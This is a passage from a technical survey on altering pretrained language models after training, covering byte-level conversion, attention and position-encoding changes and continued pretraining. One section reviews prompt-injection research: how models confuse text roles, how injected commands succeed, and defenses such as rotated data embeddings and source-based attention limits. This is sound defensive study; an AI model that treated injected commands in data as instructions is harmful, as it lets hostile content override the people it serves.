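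The conversion keeps the old input embeddings in its first step but removes the old output layer. Bolmo 7B has 4.5% more weights than Olmo 3 7B.

### Why the model looks one byte ahead

A tokenizer might split "Hello Wor!" into "Hello", " Wor" and "!", and "Hello World!" into "Hello", " World" and "!". The two texts are identical up to the "r", but a token ends there only in the first, so no rule that uses only the text so far can correctly determine in both cases whether a token ends. The same dependence on later text causes tokenization bias.

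An earlier conversion method avoided the problem by marking where a token starts instead of where it ends. A predictor can recognize a start from the first byte, but every patch then ends one byte late. In "flowerbed", the break comes after "flowerb" instead of "flower", so the patches no longer match the tokens the body learned to process.

Bolmo's predictor uses the following byte as well. It applies one learned transformation to the current byte's vector, giving *k*, and another to the next byte's vector, giving *q*. It then measures how far apart their directions are:

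boundary score(*t*) = ½ × [1 − cos(*k*ₜ, *q*ₜ₊₁)]

The patch ends if the score is above a threshold. A tokenizer's choice can depend on text further ahead, but one extra byte is enough to match it at more than 99% of positions.

When the model generates text, the next byte doesn't exist yet, so the decoder chooses among 512 symbols, two for each byte. One means that the patch continues after that byte, and the other means that it ends there. A token model makes the same decision implicitly, because choosing " Wor" instead of " World" also determines where the token ends.

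Minixhofer and colleagues compared these options on OLMo 2 1B, after training the new parts but before changing the body. The original model averaged 59.3 on the same nine tests.

| What the predictor marks | Bytes classified correctly | Score with predicted boundaries | Score with the tokenizer's boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of a token, from past text only | 96.0% | 42.5 | 58.0 |
| Start of a token, from past text only | 99.2% | 53.4 | 55.7 |
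| End of a token, with one byte of lookahead | 99.2% | 55.6 | 57.9 |

An unchanged body is evidently very sensitive to misplaced boundaries. A predictor with an error rate of about 4% per byte makes roughly one error every five or six tokens, which lowered performance by 15.5 points. Even with lookahead, the few remaining errors account for more than half of the gap to the original model.

### Two stages of training

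In stage 1, engineers freeze the body and train the new parts on 9.8 billion tokens of text. The goal is a byte model that behaves exactly like the original. The boundary predictor learns to reproduce the tokenizer's boundaries, while the encoder learns to produce patch vectors that can stand in for the old embeddings. Two vectors can be close together and still have different effects in later layers, so the program sends both through the first four layers of the body and minimizes the difference there:

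‖ body₄(patch vectors) − body₄(old embeddings) ‖

The decoder learns to give each patch the probability that the original model gives the corresponding token. If the original gives " cat" a probability of 0.27, the byte model could match it with 0.9 for the space, 0.5 for "c", 0.75 for "a" and 0.8 for a "t" that ends the patch, which multiply to 0.27. Some of the remaining 0.2 goes to a "t" that continues the patch, as in " cats". This comparison is exact because each symbol also indicates whether the patch ends there, whereas likelihood matching between two ordinary tokenizers relies on an approximation.

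Stage 2 trains all the weights on 39.3 billion tokens. The byte model learns to predict the next byte and the tokenizer's boundaries, and no longer gets a target for its output from the original model. The two stages together use about 49 billion tokens, around 1% of a typical pretraining run.

Stage 1 helps but is not essential. When Minixhofer and colleagues skipped it and used the same amount of compute for a longer stage 2, the loss was slightly higher, but the gap shrank as training went on. The gap was smaller for the larger model than for the smaller one.

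### Bolmo 7B and Olmo 3 7B

| Group of tests | Olmo 3 7B | Bolmo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and characters | 56.0 | 75.1 |
| Code | 39.5 | 40.7 |
| Mathematics | 55.3 | 48.9 |
| Multiple choice, science and technology | 66.3 | 65.5 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 77.7 | 75.8 |
| Questions answered in free text | 72.4 | 70.9 |

Much of Bolmo's improvement on characters could have come from its training data rather than from reading bytes. As a control, Minixhofer and colleagues gave the ordinary Olmo 3 the same 39.3 billion tokens of further training. Its score on characters rose by about 15 points to 71.0, compared with Bolmo's gain of 19. The training text included 75 million tokens of exercises such as reversing words or deleting letters, 0.04% of the total. Byte models that other teams trained from scratch scored between 47 and 49, below the original Olmo 3. Reading bytes therefore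 doesn't guarantee good spelling, though it seems to make spelling easier to learn.

The control also did worse than the original on most other tests. Its code score, for example, fell to 37.8. Minixhofer and colleagues therefore attribute most of Bolmo's losses to the further training, which used a narrower mix of text than Olmo's own, rather than to the change of input. If they are right, a better training mix could recover much of the lost performance.

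The improvement in code depends on the number of attempts allowed. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, Bolmo solved 74.7% and Olmo 3 solved 71.1% when each model had 16 attempts at each task. With one attempt, Bolmo solved 40.6% and Olmo 3 solved 49.0%. Bolmo's answers are more varied, but its first answer is less likely to be correct.

Bolmo generates about 125 bytes per second, compared with 150 for Olmo 3. Engineers can train it to use longer patches so that the body runs less often, but accuracy gradually falls as the patches lengthen. Bolmo becomes faster than Olmo 3 at about 6.6 bytes per patch. A token model can only use longer pieces if its vocabulary grows, and at some point the larger output layer cancels the speed gain.

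### Carrying over post-training

Bolmo started from a base model, so a developer who wants an assistant would normally have to repeat post-training on the byte version. Minixhofer and colleagues avoided this by reusing a version of Olmo 3 that reinforcement learning had already taught to follow instructions. They subtracted the base model's weights from that version's weights, layer by layer, and added the difference to Bolmo:

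new body = Bolmo body + (post-trained Olmo body − base Olmo body)

This takes no training. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, Bolmo's score rose from 31.1% to 67.4%, slightly above the post-trained Olmo 3's 66.9%.

The method changes only the body, because Bolmo's encoder and decoder have no counterpart in Olmo. The post-trained body must therefore still work with the base model's embeddings and output layer. It usually does, especially in larger models, and engineers can check before converting by putting the base model's matrices back into the post-trained token model and rerunning the tests. The result above comes from one test of the skill that the reinforcement learning had targeted, so it doesn't show that conversation quality or refusals carry over equally well. Adding weight differences after the hypernetwork swap had restored only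 part of the lost conversation quality.

### Distillation into H-Net models

Bao, Leng and colleagues (2026) tried a similar conversion on models outside the Olmo family in *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models*. They turned Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B into versions of H-Net, a byte model that groups bytes into patches, which Hwang, Wang and Gu introduced in 2025. They kept the one-byte lookahead and the 512 output symbols but trained the model's parts one after another.

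The encoder first learns to reproduce the old embeddings. The encoder and body then train together by distillation from the original model. The model now reads bytes but still outputs tokens through its old output layer, so the usual Kullback–Leibler formula for distillation applies. Next, the boundary predictor trains while the rest stays fixed. Each of these three steps uses 10 billion bytes of training data. Finally, engineers replace the output layer with a byte decoder and train the model on another 95 billion bytes to predict the next byte.

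After conversion, Llama's average score on eight tests fell by 2.9 points and Qwen's by 2.2. In the earlier H-Net work, the same Llama model lost 3.0 points after training on 189 billion bytes, so the new procedure did about as well with a third less data. On MMLU, Llama fell from 56.0 to 51.8 and Qwen from 73.0 to 68.5, so they kept 86% and 91% of their margins over random guessing.

The conversion hurt performance much more in mathematics, which is not the main subject of any of those eight tests. Qwen3 4B scored 84.2% on GSM8K before the conversion and 53.5% after it. A version that had gone through distillation but still used the tokenizer's boundaries and wrote tokens scored 79.6%, so most of the loss came later, when the model had to place its own boundaries and write bytes. The team also tested a decoder that predicts the byte after next and passes that prediction to the boundary predictor.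 It matched the 512-symbol decoder on most tests but scored only 37.4% on GSM8K, so small boundary errors probably accumulate over a long calculation. The training text came from the general web, and a shortage of mathematics in it may also have contributed to the loss.

The first step of this procedure mattered a lot. When Bao and colleagues skipped it and used its share of the training for distillation instead, Llama scored 31.2% on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, rather than 70.7%. Bolmo lost little without stage 1, but that run had about 46 billion tokens of training, while Bao and colleagues' run had the equivalent of about 5 billion. Aligning the encoder first may mainly reduce the amount of training needed, which matters most when training is short.

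The two methods share one starting model, OLMo 2 1B, which averages 61.9 on seven tests. Bolmo 1B averages 60.4 and the H-Net version averages 58.1.

### Qwen3.8-27B without patches

*One Byte, One Token* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, November 2026) went further by removing the patches. It reports converting Qwen3.8-27B, an assistant model, into a model whose body runs once for every byte.

Qwen's vocabulary already includes all 256 single bytes, from which the tokenizer builds its longer tokens. To convert the model, the team kept those entries and 128 places for special markers and deleted the rest, which cut the vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384. The weights in the body did not change, but before further training the converted model predicted text very badly. Its loss in English was 4.43 bits per byte, compared with 0.59 for the original.

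The team then trained all the weights for about 1,430 processor-hours, with 4.8 billion bytes of text counting towards the loss. Just over half of that came from Wikipedia. The original model wrote the rest, including conversations about each of 12,126 Chinese characters. Generating this text took at least another 760 processor-hours. Zhang and colleagues used the original model's text because, in pilot runs, a model trained on its own current answers kept its accuracy, while four training recipes that used other people's data lowered it by 5 to 14 points.

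Training began with dictionary entries and conversations, to teach the model how bytes form characters and words. The model's English recovered within 100 steps, but its Chinese took far longer, because the original model had almost never processed a Chinese character as separate bytes. At the end of this stage, the model got 29 of 30 general questions right but 0 of 12 when asked for the Chinese for an English technical term such as "gradient descent". It got 11 of 12 right when asked to explain the English terms in Chinese. So it still had the knowledge and could write Chinese, but it had lost the connection between the concepts and their Chinese names.

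The second stage added Wikipedia text, and after 3,000 steps the model translated all 12 terms correctly. Twelve terms are too few to measure accuracy precisely, but a change from none correct to all correct is hard to explain by chance.

Other losses were harder to reverse. In some pilot runs, Zhang and colleagues trained the model on a narrow set of text first and on normal data afterwards. The normal data corrected the model's behaviour but did not restore the abilities it had lost. They give no figures for this, and longer training might have helped. They responded by mixing general conversations into the training from the first step, which prevents the loss.

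The table compares the finished model with the original, both when it answers directly and when it first writes out its reasoning.

| Test | Original, direct | Byte model, direct | Original, with reasoning | Byte model, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.4 | 96.0 | 97.0 | 93.0 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 92.8 | 93.6 | 94.0 | 95.4 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 92.7 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 88.4 |
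| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 79.4 | 78.1 | 80.1 | 78.8 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 88.1 | 83.4 | 89.9 | 85.4 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 81.9 | 76.2 | 87.8 | 88.2 |

The converted model loses 4 to 6 points on Chinese exams, on following instructions without reasoning, and on GSM8K with reasoning. Most of the other differences are small enough that the choice of questions could explain them. The team did not test whether the model still refuses harmful requests, although the conversion could have made the original assistant less safe.

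Without reasoning, the model's score on CUTE, an English test of spelling and word manipulation, rose from 75.2% to 84.0% after conversion, and its score on a similar Chinese test rose from 81.6% to 93.9%. The original model can mostly make up for the letters hidden by its tokens if it reasons first. With reasoning, it scored 89.4% on CUTE and the byte model scored 91.2%. The original model was not trained on the same text as a control, so the data may explain part of the improvement, as it did in Bolmo.

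The byte model generates text more slowly than the original because it produces only one byte per step, and both models take about the same number of steps per second. On the same processor, it generated 7.7 Chinese characters per second, compared with 33.1 for the original, and English slowed by about as much. With a Chinese input of 65,536 bytes, the wait for the first output grew from 4.5 seconds to 30. Adding a component that drafts several bytes at once might bring the speed for a single user back to 70% or 80% of the original, according to an estimate based on other hardware.

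Writing one byte at a time also makes the model more likely to get stuck in a loop, because it makes several choices for each one the original made. In use, 46% of its answers contained repeated phrases, compared with 6% for another commercial model. The usual remedy, a penalty on tokens that have already appeared, had no effect, since nearly every common byte appears within a few words. Further training on pairs of good and bad answers reduced the share of faulty answers from 11.9% to 7.7%, but lowered accuracy on a set of GSM8K problems from 97.7% to 80.7%. When the model was trained on its own short, correct answers before the pairs, accuracy was 92.7%.

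### How far the body depends on its tokenizer

Much of what the body does seems not to depend on the old tokens. Qwen's body had learned almost everything from text split into word pieces, yet after modest training on bytes it solved mathematics and programming problems about as well as before. The internal organization of Bolmo's body also changed so little that a weight difference computed from Olmo worked in Bolmo.

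Where the pieces end matters more, at least until the body has adapted. Bao and colleagues' boundary predictor nearly always ended a patch just before a space, as the tokenizer had done. When they penalized boundaries at spaces, Llama's score on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a short passage, fell from 72.9% to 58.5%. In the Qwen conversion, the body learned to do without these boundaries, but this took full training.

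A byte model with patches may therefore keep some of the tokenizer's weaknesses. Bao and colleagues distorted the HellaSwag passages by dropping or repeating letters, changing capitals or putting spaces between letters. The original Qwen3 4B kept 68% of its margin over guessing, while the finished byte version kept 53%. For Llama, the figures were 60% and 55%. Reading bytes does make this weakness easier to reduce with training. After ten training passes over distorted examples, a version of Llama that reads bytes but writes tokens improved from 48.8% to 56.1% on passages with spaces between letters, while the token model stayed at 46.6%.

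Knowledge about individual characters was harder to carry over. When asked which of four Chinese characters sounded like a given one, the converted Qwen3.8 scored 57.5%, down from 96.5% before conversion, although its training text included the pronunciation of each character. It also got worse at counting the strokes in a character, and reasoning didn't help. With reasoning, it scored 34%, compared with 69% for the original. The original probably stored many of these facts with each character's token, and the converted model retrieves them less reliably from the character's three bytes.

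A model can lose whole languages in the same way. Zhang and colleagues trained their byte model only on Chinese and English, then ran a small test in 22 languages. The model could copy a sentence correctly in all of them, but without reasoning it translated and answered questions properly in only 11, compared with 21 for the original. When asked in Hindi for the capital of India, it answered "Hindi". Since the model could still copy, the likely cause is the lack of training text in the languages it lost, but the team did not test whether adding such text would restore them.

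## Changing attention, position encoding and input roles after pretraining

Engineers can also replace parts of the model body. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) surveys such conversions. Some turn an ordinary model into a mixture of experts, which uses only part of its weights for each token. Others turn it into a diffusion model, in which a token can use later text as well as earlier text. Much recent work concerns attention, because it takes more computation as the text gets longer.

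### Storing fewer keys and values

Besides the value *v*, an attention layer computes a query *q* and a key *k* for each token. The weight that position *i* gives to the value at an earlier position *j* depends on

score(*i*, *j*) = *q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ ÷ √*d*

where *d* is the length of the vectors. A softmax turns the scores into weights. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units known as heads. During generation, the model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to compute them again.

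Qwen 2.5 7B has 28 query heads per layer, each using vectors of 128 numbers. If each head had its own keys and values, a layer would store 28 × 128 × 2 = 7,168 numbers per token. The model uses grouped-query attention, in which seven query heads share one set of keys and values, so a layer stores only 1,024. In 2023, Ainslie and colleagues converted a finished model to this design by averaging the key and value matrices within each group. They then trained the model for about 5% of its original pretraining, which brought its quality close to the original's.

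Latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced, stores a compressed vector for each token and computes the keys of all heads from it:

keys = (*x* *A*) *B*

Here *x* is the token's vector at that layer, and the model stores only *x* *A*. It treats values the same way, with their own matrices. *TransMLA* (2025) converts Qwen 2.5 7B to this design without increasing the amount stored. One way to do this is to use the old key matrix, which produces 4 × 128 = 512 numbers, as *A*. *B* then copies each block of 128 numbers seven times, as grouped-query attention already does, so the converted layer gives exactly the same output as before. Further training can then make the seven copies differ, which grouped-query attention doesn't allow.

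The conversion is exact only without rotary position encoding, the usual way of making the attention score depend on distance. According to *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026), for models that use this encoding, TransMLA concentrates the most important positional information in a few heads and applies the encoding only to the first, which makes the result approximate. *CARE* (2026) tries to reduce the error of such conversions by choosing the two matrices to preserve the layer's output on sample text rather than the old weights, and by dividing the available storage according to how hard each part is to compress.

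### Linear attention

Even a compressed store grows with every token. Linear attention and related recurrent layers replace it with a matrix *S* of fixed size, which the model updates at each token:

*S*ₜ = *F*ₜ *S*ₜ₋₁ + *k*ₜᵀ *v*ₜ

output(*t*) = *q*ₜ *S*ₜ

The matrix *F* lets old information fade. The computation per token does not grow with the length of the text, but the state can hold only a limited amount of information. Suppose *F* changes nothing and each value is a single number. A token with key (1, 0) and value 5, followed by one with key (0, 1) and value 2, gives the state (5, 2), and the query (1, 0) returns 5. A third token with key (0.6, 0.8) and value 10 changes the state to (11, 10), and the same query now returns 11. Models that use only such layers are therefore weak at recalling details, and many conversions produce a hybrid that keeps some ordinary attention layers.

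Chen, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right*, converted the Qwen3 models as follows.

1. Each recurrent layer starts with the query, key, value and output matrices of the attention layer it might replace. Where several heads shared keys and values, each gets its own copy.
2. Each new layer learns separately to reproduce the output of its attention layer, while the rest of the model stays fixed.
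3. The program swaps in one new layer at a time and tests the model. It keeps the quarter of the attention layers whose replacement damages recall most, relative to the damage to common-sense reasoning.
4. The hybrid learns from the original model by distillation on 1 billion tokens.
5. It then trains on another 1 billion tokens, with longer texts and a lower learning rate.

The procedure takes 2.3 billion tokens, less than 0.01% of Qwen3's pretraining data. The earlier methods that Chen and colleagues list needed between 7 billion and 400 billion. They describe the converted models as comparable to the originals and better on long texts. At a context of 1 million tokens, the original 1.7-billion-weight model ran out of memory and the converted one did not. They also note that hybrids made by distillation usually do worse than hybrids trained from scratch, and warn that conversion may weaken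 behaviour learned in post-training. The procedure trains on general text, so it has the same weakness as a tokenizer swap done without examples of refusals.

Researchers don't agree on how to choose the layers that keep ordinary attention. *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) chooses them by how closely the hybrid's predictions match the original model's. This worked better than spacing the layers evenly or relying on special test sets, but it requires a separate distillation run for each layer. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) avoids these repeated runs by first training a linear-attention replacement for every layer. It then freezes both versions of each layer, runs them side by side, and ranks the layers by an adjustable number for each layer that sets the mix of the two versions.

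### Extending the context window

Rotary encoding splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and turns each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score then depends on how far apart two tokens are:

score(*i*, *j*) = *q*ᵢ · *R*(*j* − *i*) *k*ⱼ ÷ √*d*

Here *R* is the rotation for that distance. Pair number *m* turns by *b*^(−2(*m* − 1)/*d*) radians per token, where *b* is usually 10,000. With *d* = 64, the first pair turns by 1 radian per token and the last by 0.00013. Over a context of 32,000 tokens, the last pair turns by about 4.3 radians, which is less than a full circle, so in a longer text it reaches angles that never occurred in training, and performance drops sharply.

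Engineers extend the window by making the pairs turn more slowly. Position interpolation divides every speed by the extension factor, so doubling the window gives a distance of 64,000 tokens the angle that 32,000 had before. YaRN, a popular refinement, slows the slow pairs and leaves the fast ones nearly unchanged. Raising *b*, as the K2 Team did for K2-Horizon, has a similar effect. None of these methods adds weights, but all need further training on long texts to work well.

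In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) found that without that training, a model using YaRN kept a low loss on texts twice as long as its original window but couldn't find facts placed far back. It did about as well as a model that received only the last part of the text. In their explanation, attention heads that focus on nearby positions rely on the fast pairs, while heads that focus on related content rely on the slow ones. Any method that keeps the slow pairs within familiar angles has to compress them, which shifts the attention given to distant content.

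### Removing position encodings

Gelberg and colleagues propose deleting the position encoding from every layer of the trained model and continuing pretraining for a while at the original text length. The model can still work out the order of tokens because each position can use only the tokens before it. Earlier researchers proved that a single attention layer can recover positions from this restriction.

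A model trained without position encodings from the start learns more slowly than one with them. Its initial embeddings are all small and nearly alike, so attention weights all earlier tokens almost equally, and the training signal that would make the weights differ is weak. If a text repeats a single token, every position has the same vector and the signal is exactly zero. From the first training step, rotary encoding makes attention scores vary with the distance between tokens.

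The team tested removing rotary position encoding late in training, using models with half a billion parameters trained on 16 billion tokens. A model that used rotary encoding for the first 14 billion tokens and none for the last 2 billion ended with the same loss as one that used it throughout, and a lower loss than one that never used it.

They then altered finished models. SmolLM 360M, originally trained on 600 billion tokens, regained over 95% of its performance on ordinary tests after less than 5 billion tokens of further training, or 0.8% of the original amount. After 120 billion tokens it did better than before the change, but some of the gain may come from the extra data, which was a fifth of the original amount. SmolLM 1.7B and Llama 2 7B, the largest model tested, were each trained on 20 billion more tokens. The table shows average scores on long texts. The first row averages five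 tasks and the others three, so scores aren't comparable across rows.

| Model | Unchanged | Best rotary scaling | Encoding removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 360M | 3.0 | 19.9 | 30.5 |
| SmolLM 1.7B | 3.1 | 18.5 | 21.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20.0 | 21.9 | 26.1 |

The comparison is biased towards removal, because the models with position encoding removed had billions of tokens of further training and the scaled ones had none. Developers normally train on long texts after scaling, and these results don't show that removal works better than this. Chen and colleagues use a related idea in their hybrids, removing rotary encoding from the remaining attention layers, which handle long distances, and adding it to the recurrent layers, which mostly handle short ones.

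### One embedding for instructions and data

An assistant often receives its developer's instructions, a user's request and the text of a web page or email in a single input. A token has the same embedding in every part. Special markers show where each part begins, but the model has to learn from examples to follow text in one part and only process text in another. When it fails, it may treat a sentence in a document as a command, which is known as prompt injection.

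Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no amount of training can guarantee the separation in such a design. If someone has to judge from a vector whether it came from a trusted source, and both sources are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

error = ½ × (1 − TV)

TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two sources produce vectors in the same proportions and 1 when they never produce the same vector. At a distance of 0.9, even the best possible classifier misidentifies the source 5% of the time. The input embeddings overlap because words such as "write" occur in both instructions and documents. In later layers, a token's vector also depends on the surrounding tokens, and Pant and colleagues assume the vectors still overlap but don't prove it. The argument therefore doesn't rule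 out a model that infers the source well from context.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how well current models distinguish between text in five roles: system, user, the model's own reasoning, its reply, and tool output. They placed each passage of ordinary web text between the markers for each role, then trained a linear classifier to recognize the role from the model's internal vectors. Since the passages were identical across roles, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers.

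In a test conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the classifier gave the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning. This probability was 83% without any markers and 85% when the markers labelled the whole conversation as user text. Across four models with 20 to 120 billion weights, the classifier gave text written by users a 76% to 88% probability of being user text, even when the markers labelled it as tool output. So these models represent a passage's role mainly by how it is written. Position mattered most for system instructions. The probability of the system role fell steadily with distance from the start of the input, and adding system markers made no difference.

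*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studied what eight models do when the system and user instructions conflict. It used 41 pairs of harmless instructions, such as answering in plain text or in a structured format. All the models followed either instruction at least 94% of the time when it was given alone. When the two conflicted, the models followed the system instruction between 10% and 96% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest rate, and it followed the system instruction less often than it followed the same instruction when both came from the user.

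Before Llama 3.1 8B wrote anything, a linear classifier could predict from its internal vectors which side of a conflict the model would follow, with 97% accuracy. Predictions based only on the type of conflict and the style of the prompt were 80% accurate. On four of the conflicts, adding a fixed vector at layer 12 raised the share of proper answers that followed the system message from 13% to 53%. Using the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it to only 16%, so a direction that predicts the model's behavior may not be effective for changing it. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tried this intervention on only one model.

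### A separate representation for data

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, change the input so that the model doesn't have to infer the role. The application labels each part of the input as instructions or data. Instruction tokens keep their usual embeddings, while the embedding of every data token turns by 90 degrees, two numbers at a time:

(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, *x*₄, …) → (−*x*₂, *x*₁, −*x*₄, *x*₃, …)

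An embedding of (3, 4, 1, 2) becomes (−4, 3, −2, 1). The new vector has the same length and is at right angles to the old one, so the two versions of a token are easy to tell apart. The method adds no weights and reuses the whole embedding matrix. Because the application sets the labels, text inside a document cannot change them.

The model must then learn to use the rotated embeddings. Zverev and colleagues trained six base models on 51,800 ordinary examples of instructions and responses, with no examples of injected commands. Each run took at most three hours on eight processors. They compared the resulting models with an unmodified model that received the same training, but with special markers and a prompt explaining which part of the input was data.

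The separation test inserts an unrelated instruction into either the instruction part or the data part of the input. A model scores well if it follows the instruction in the instruction part and ignores it in the data part. ASIDE raised this score in every model, by between 12 points (Llama 2 7B, from 68.7% to 81.0%) and 44 points (Mistral 7B). The table shows how often the unmodified model and the ASIDE version carried out instructions they should follow, and how often injected commands succeeded on two benchmarks.

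| Model | Follows instructions | Injections succeed, BIPIA text | Injections succeed, StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 38.8% → 39.1% | 19.0% → 4.8% | 44.3% → 43.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 60.3% → 61.9% | 15.8% → 3.0% | 45.3% → 31.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3% → 63.0% | 13.6% → 4.1% | 43.3% → 41.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.7% → 72.6% | 18.3% → 14.5% | 60.3% → 34.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.9% → 66.3% | 10.2% → 2.8% | 47.0% → 8.1% |
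| Mistral 7B | 45.0% → 25.3% | 11.1% → 0.5% | 33.4% → 9.6% |

Zverev and colleagues report no loss of performance, but two models became worse at following instructions. They suspect that a flaw in the test explains the decline for Mistral, whose score on a second test, AlpacaEval, rose slightly. Llama 3.1 8B scored lower on both tests, falling from 89.3% to 86.6% on AlpacaEval. Protection against users who tried to override the system's instructions improved less. Their attempts succeeded less often on two benchmarks, with little or no change on two others.

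The rotation appears to cause the improvement. When the researchers gave the injected words their ordinary embeddings again, the trained model followed those words almost twice as often. A linear classifier could tell instructions from data perfectly in the first layer of an ASIDE model, and nearly as well in later layers. With an older method that adds a learned vector to data tokens, the classifier was also perfect in the first layer, but in later layers it did no better than with the unmodified model. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) addresses this decline by adding a learned role vector at every layer.

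Injections still succeed against ASIDE models, so marking each token's source isn't enough to make a model ignore injected commands. The tests also covered only single-turn inputs and models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. All six were base models, so a developer adding the rotation to a finished assistant would have to check whether the assistant keeps the behavior it learned in post-training.

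### Limiting attention by source

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, use the labels to restrict what the model can read. Each token has one of four labels, for the system, the model's own output, the user or other trusted content, and untrusted content. A small table *B* adds a learned number to every attention score, depending on the labels *r* of the two tokens:

score(*i*, *j*) = *q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ ÷ √*d* + *B*(*r*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ)

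Most entries start at zero, but those that govern how the model's output and the user's text attend to untrusted content start at a large negative number. An entry of −10, for example, would multiply an untrusted token's attention weight by about 0.00005 before the weights are rescaled to add up to one. The model also learns an embedding for each label.

Zhang and colleagues added these parts to four finished assistants. They first trained the models on 105,000 general examples so they could work normally with the new parts, then on 60,200 examples that taught them to ignore untrusted text. The table gives the share of injections that succeeded on a benchmark not used in training. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the altered model's answers to the original's on ordinary requests, where 50% means equal quality.

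| Model | Original | Same kind of training, no new parts | With source labels | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 360M | 33.8% | 13.9% | 0.05% | 49.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.3% | 2.3% | 0.03% | 48.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 34.8% | 3.7% | 0.00% | 60.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.6% | 17.8% | 0.03% | 42.7% |

The attention table provides nearly all the protection against injections. When the researchers set its entries to zero in the trained models, between 8% and 98% of injections succeeded, depending on the model and benchmark. Quality depended on the general training. Without it, the judge preferred the altered models only 18% to 29% of the time.

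These success rates are far lower than ASIDE's, but they come from a much cruder restriction. The model ignores everything labelled untrusted, including legitimate content, so it couldn't summarize a web page with that label. In the training examples, only the injected command was labelled untrusted, and the text around it counted as trusted. A real application can usually identify a document's source but not which sentence in it is hostile. Zhang and colleagues suggest dividing documents into trusted and untrusted ones, but the application would then have to determine which documents are safe for the model to read.

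## What continued pretraining can and cannot restore

Most of the repairs described so far end with continued pretraining on ordinary text, to recover abilities that the change damaged. Developers also use continued pretraining alone to correct an early choice of data. For example, the model may have seen too little German or legal text, or its corpus may be out of date. The model may learn the new material poorly, and it may also forget old material.

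### Raising the learning rate again

By the end of pretraining, the learning rate is usually close to zero, and a model that continues training at that rate changes very little. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) raised the learning rate back towards its original peak over a short warm-up, lowered it again over the rest of the run, and mixed some of the old data into the new (replay).

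"Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models" tested continued pretraining on models with 405 million parameters. The models were first trained on one English collection, then on hundreds of billions of tokens of either different English text or German. Some of the original data was mixed into the second stage, making up 5% of the tokens for English and 25% for German. The resulting models roughly matched ones trained from scratch on the old and new data together, both in final loss and in average benchmark scores. A model with 10 billion parameters did the same for English. When new text is this plentiful, continued pretraining can almost completely correct the original choice of data.

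A higher peak learning rate helps the model learn the new text but makes it forget more of the old. Raising the rate at all causes some of this forgetting, and developers can avoid that part by starting from a version saved before the rate fell. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, DeepSeek started from such a version of DeepSeek-V2 and trained it on 6 trillion more tokens, with 30% replay of earlier training data. The model became much better at code and kept most of its general language ability.

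Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, compared two learning-rate schedules in models with 150 million weights and only 4 million tokens of the new kind of text. In the first, a single schedule covered both the general and the new text, and the learning rate fell only in the last 10% of training. In the second, the rate fell to its minimum on the general text and then started again for the new text. The single schedule helped as much as having 2.8 to 9.9 times more of the new text. Kotha and Liang therefore ask developers to publish the model from before the learning rate falls, since most people who adapt an open model have only the final version.

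### Learning and forgetting at different replay shares

Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, trained NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 on about 12.4 billion tokens, with legal text as the new material in one set of runs and German in another. NVIDIA has published much of this model's pretraining data, so they could replay the real thing. They measured learning by the loss on new text held out from training, and forgetting by

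forgetting = Σ over sources *w* × max(0, loss after − loss before)

where *w* is each source's share of the general data. The maximum stops an improvement on one source from hiding a decline on another. They also measured the average fall in accuracy over four groups of benchmarks.

| New text | Replay share | Loss on new text | Forgetting (loss) | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
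| Legal | before training | 1.492 | | |
| | 0% | 0.972 | 0.553 | 12.2 |
| | 10% | 0.967 | 0.125 | 6.7 |
| | 20% | 0.970 | 0.082 | 5.5 |
| | 50% | 0.992 | 0.024 | 3.6 |
| German | before training | 2.478 | | |
| | 0% | 1.793 | 0.407 | 9.6 |
| | 17% | 1.810 | 0.122 | 6.7 |
| | 32% | 1.813 | 0.077 | 4.9 |
| | 65% | 1.872 | 0.051 | 2.9 |

Each row is a single run, so small differences such as 0.972 against 0.967 mean little. The first 10% of replay removed more than three quarters of the forgetting measured by loss, but less than half of the drop in accuracy. At 50% replay, the general loss had almost returned to its old level, but the model still scored 3.6 points lower on the benchmarks. A developer who tracks only the loss will therefore underestimate how much the model has forgotten.

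Replay reduced learning surprisingly little. With 50% replay, the model still made 96% of the improvement in legal loss that it made without replay. One reason is that the legal corpus holds only about 5 billion tokens. The run without replay went through it about two and a half times, so replay mostly replaced repeated readings. In the German run with 65% replay, the model didn't get through the German text even once, and it made 88% of the improvement it made without replay.

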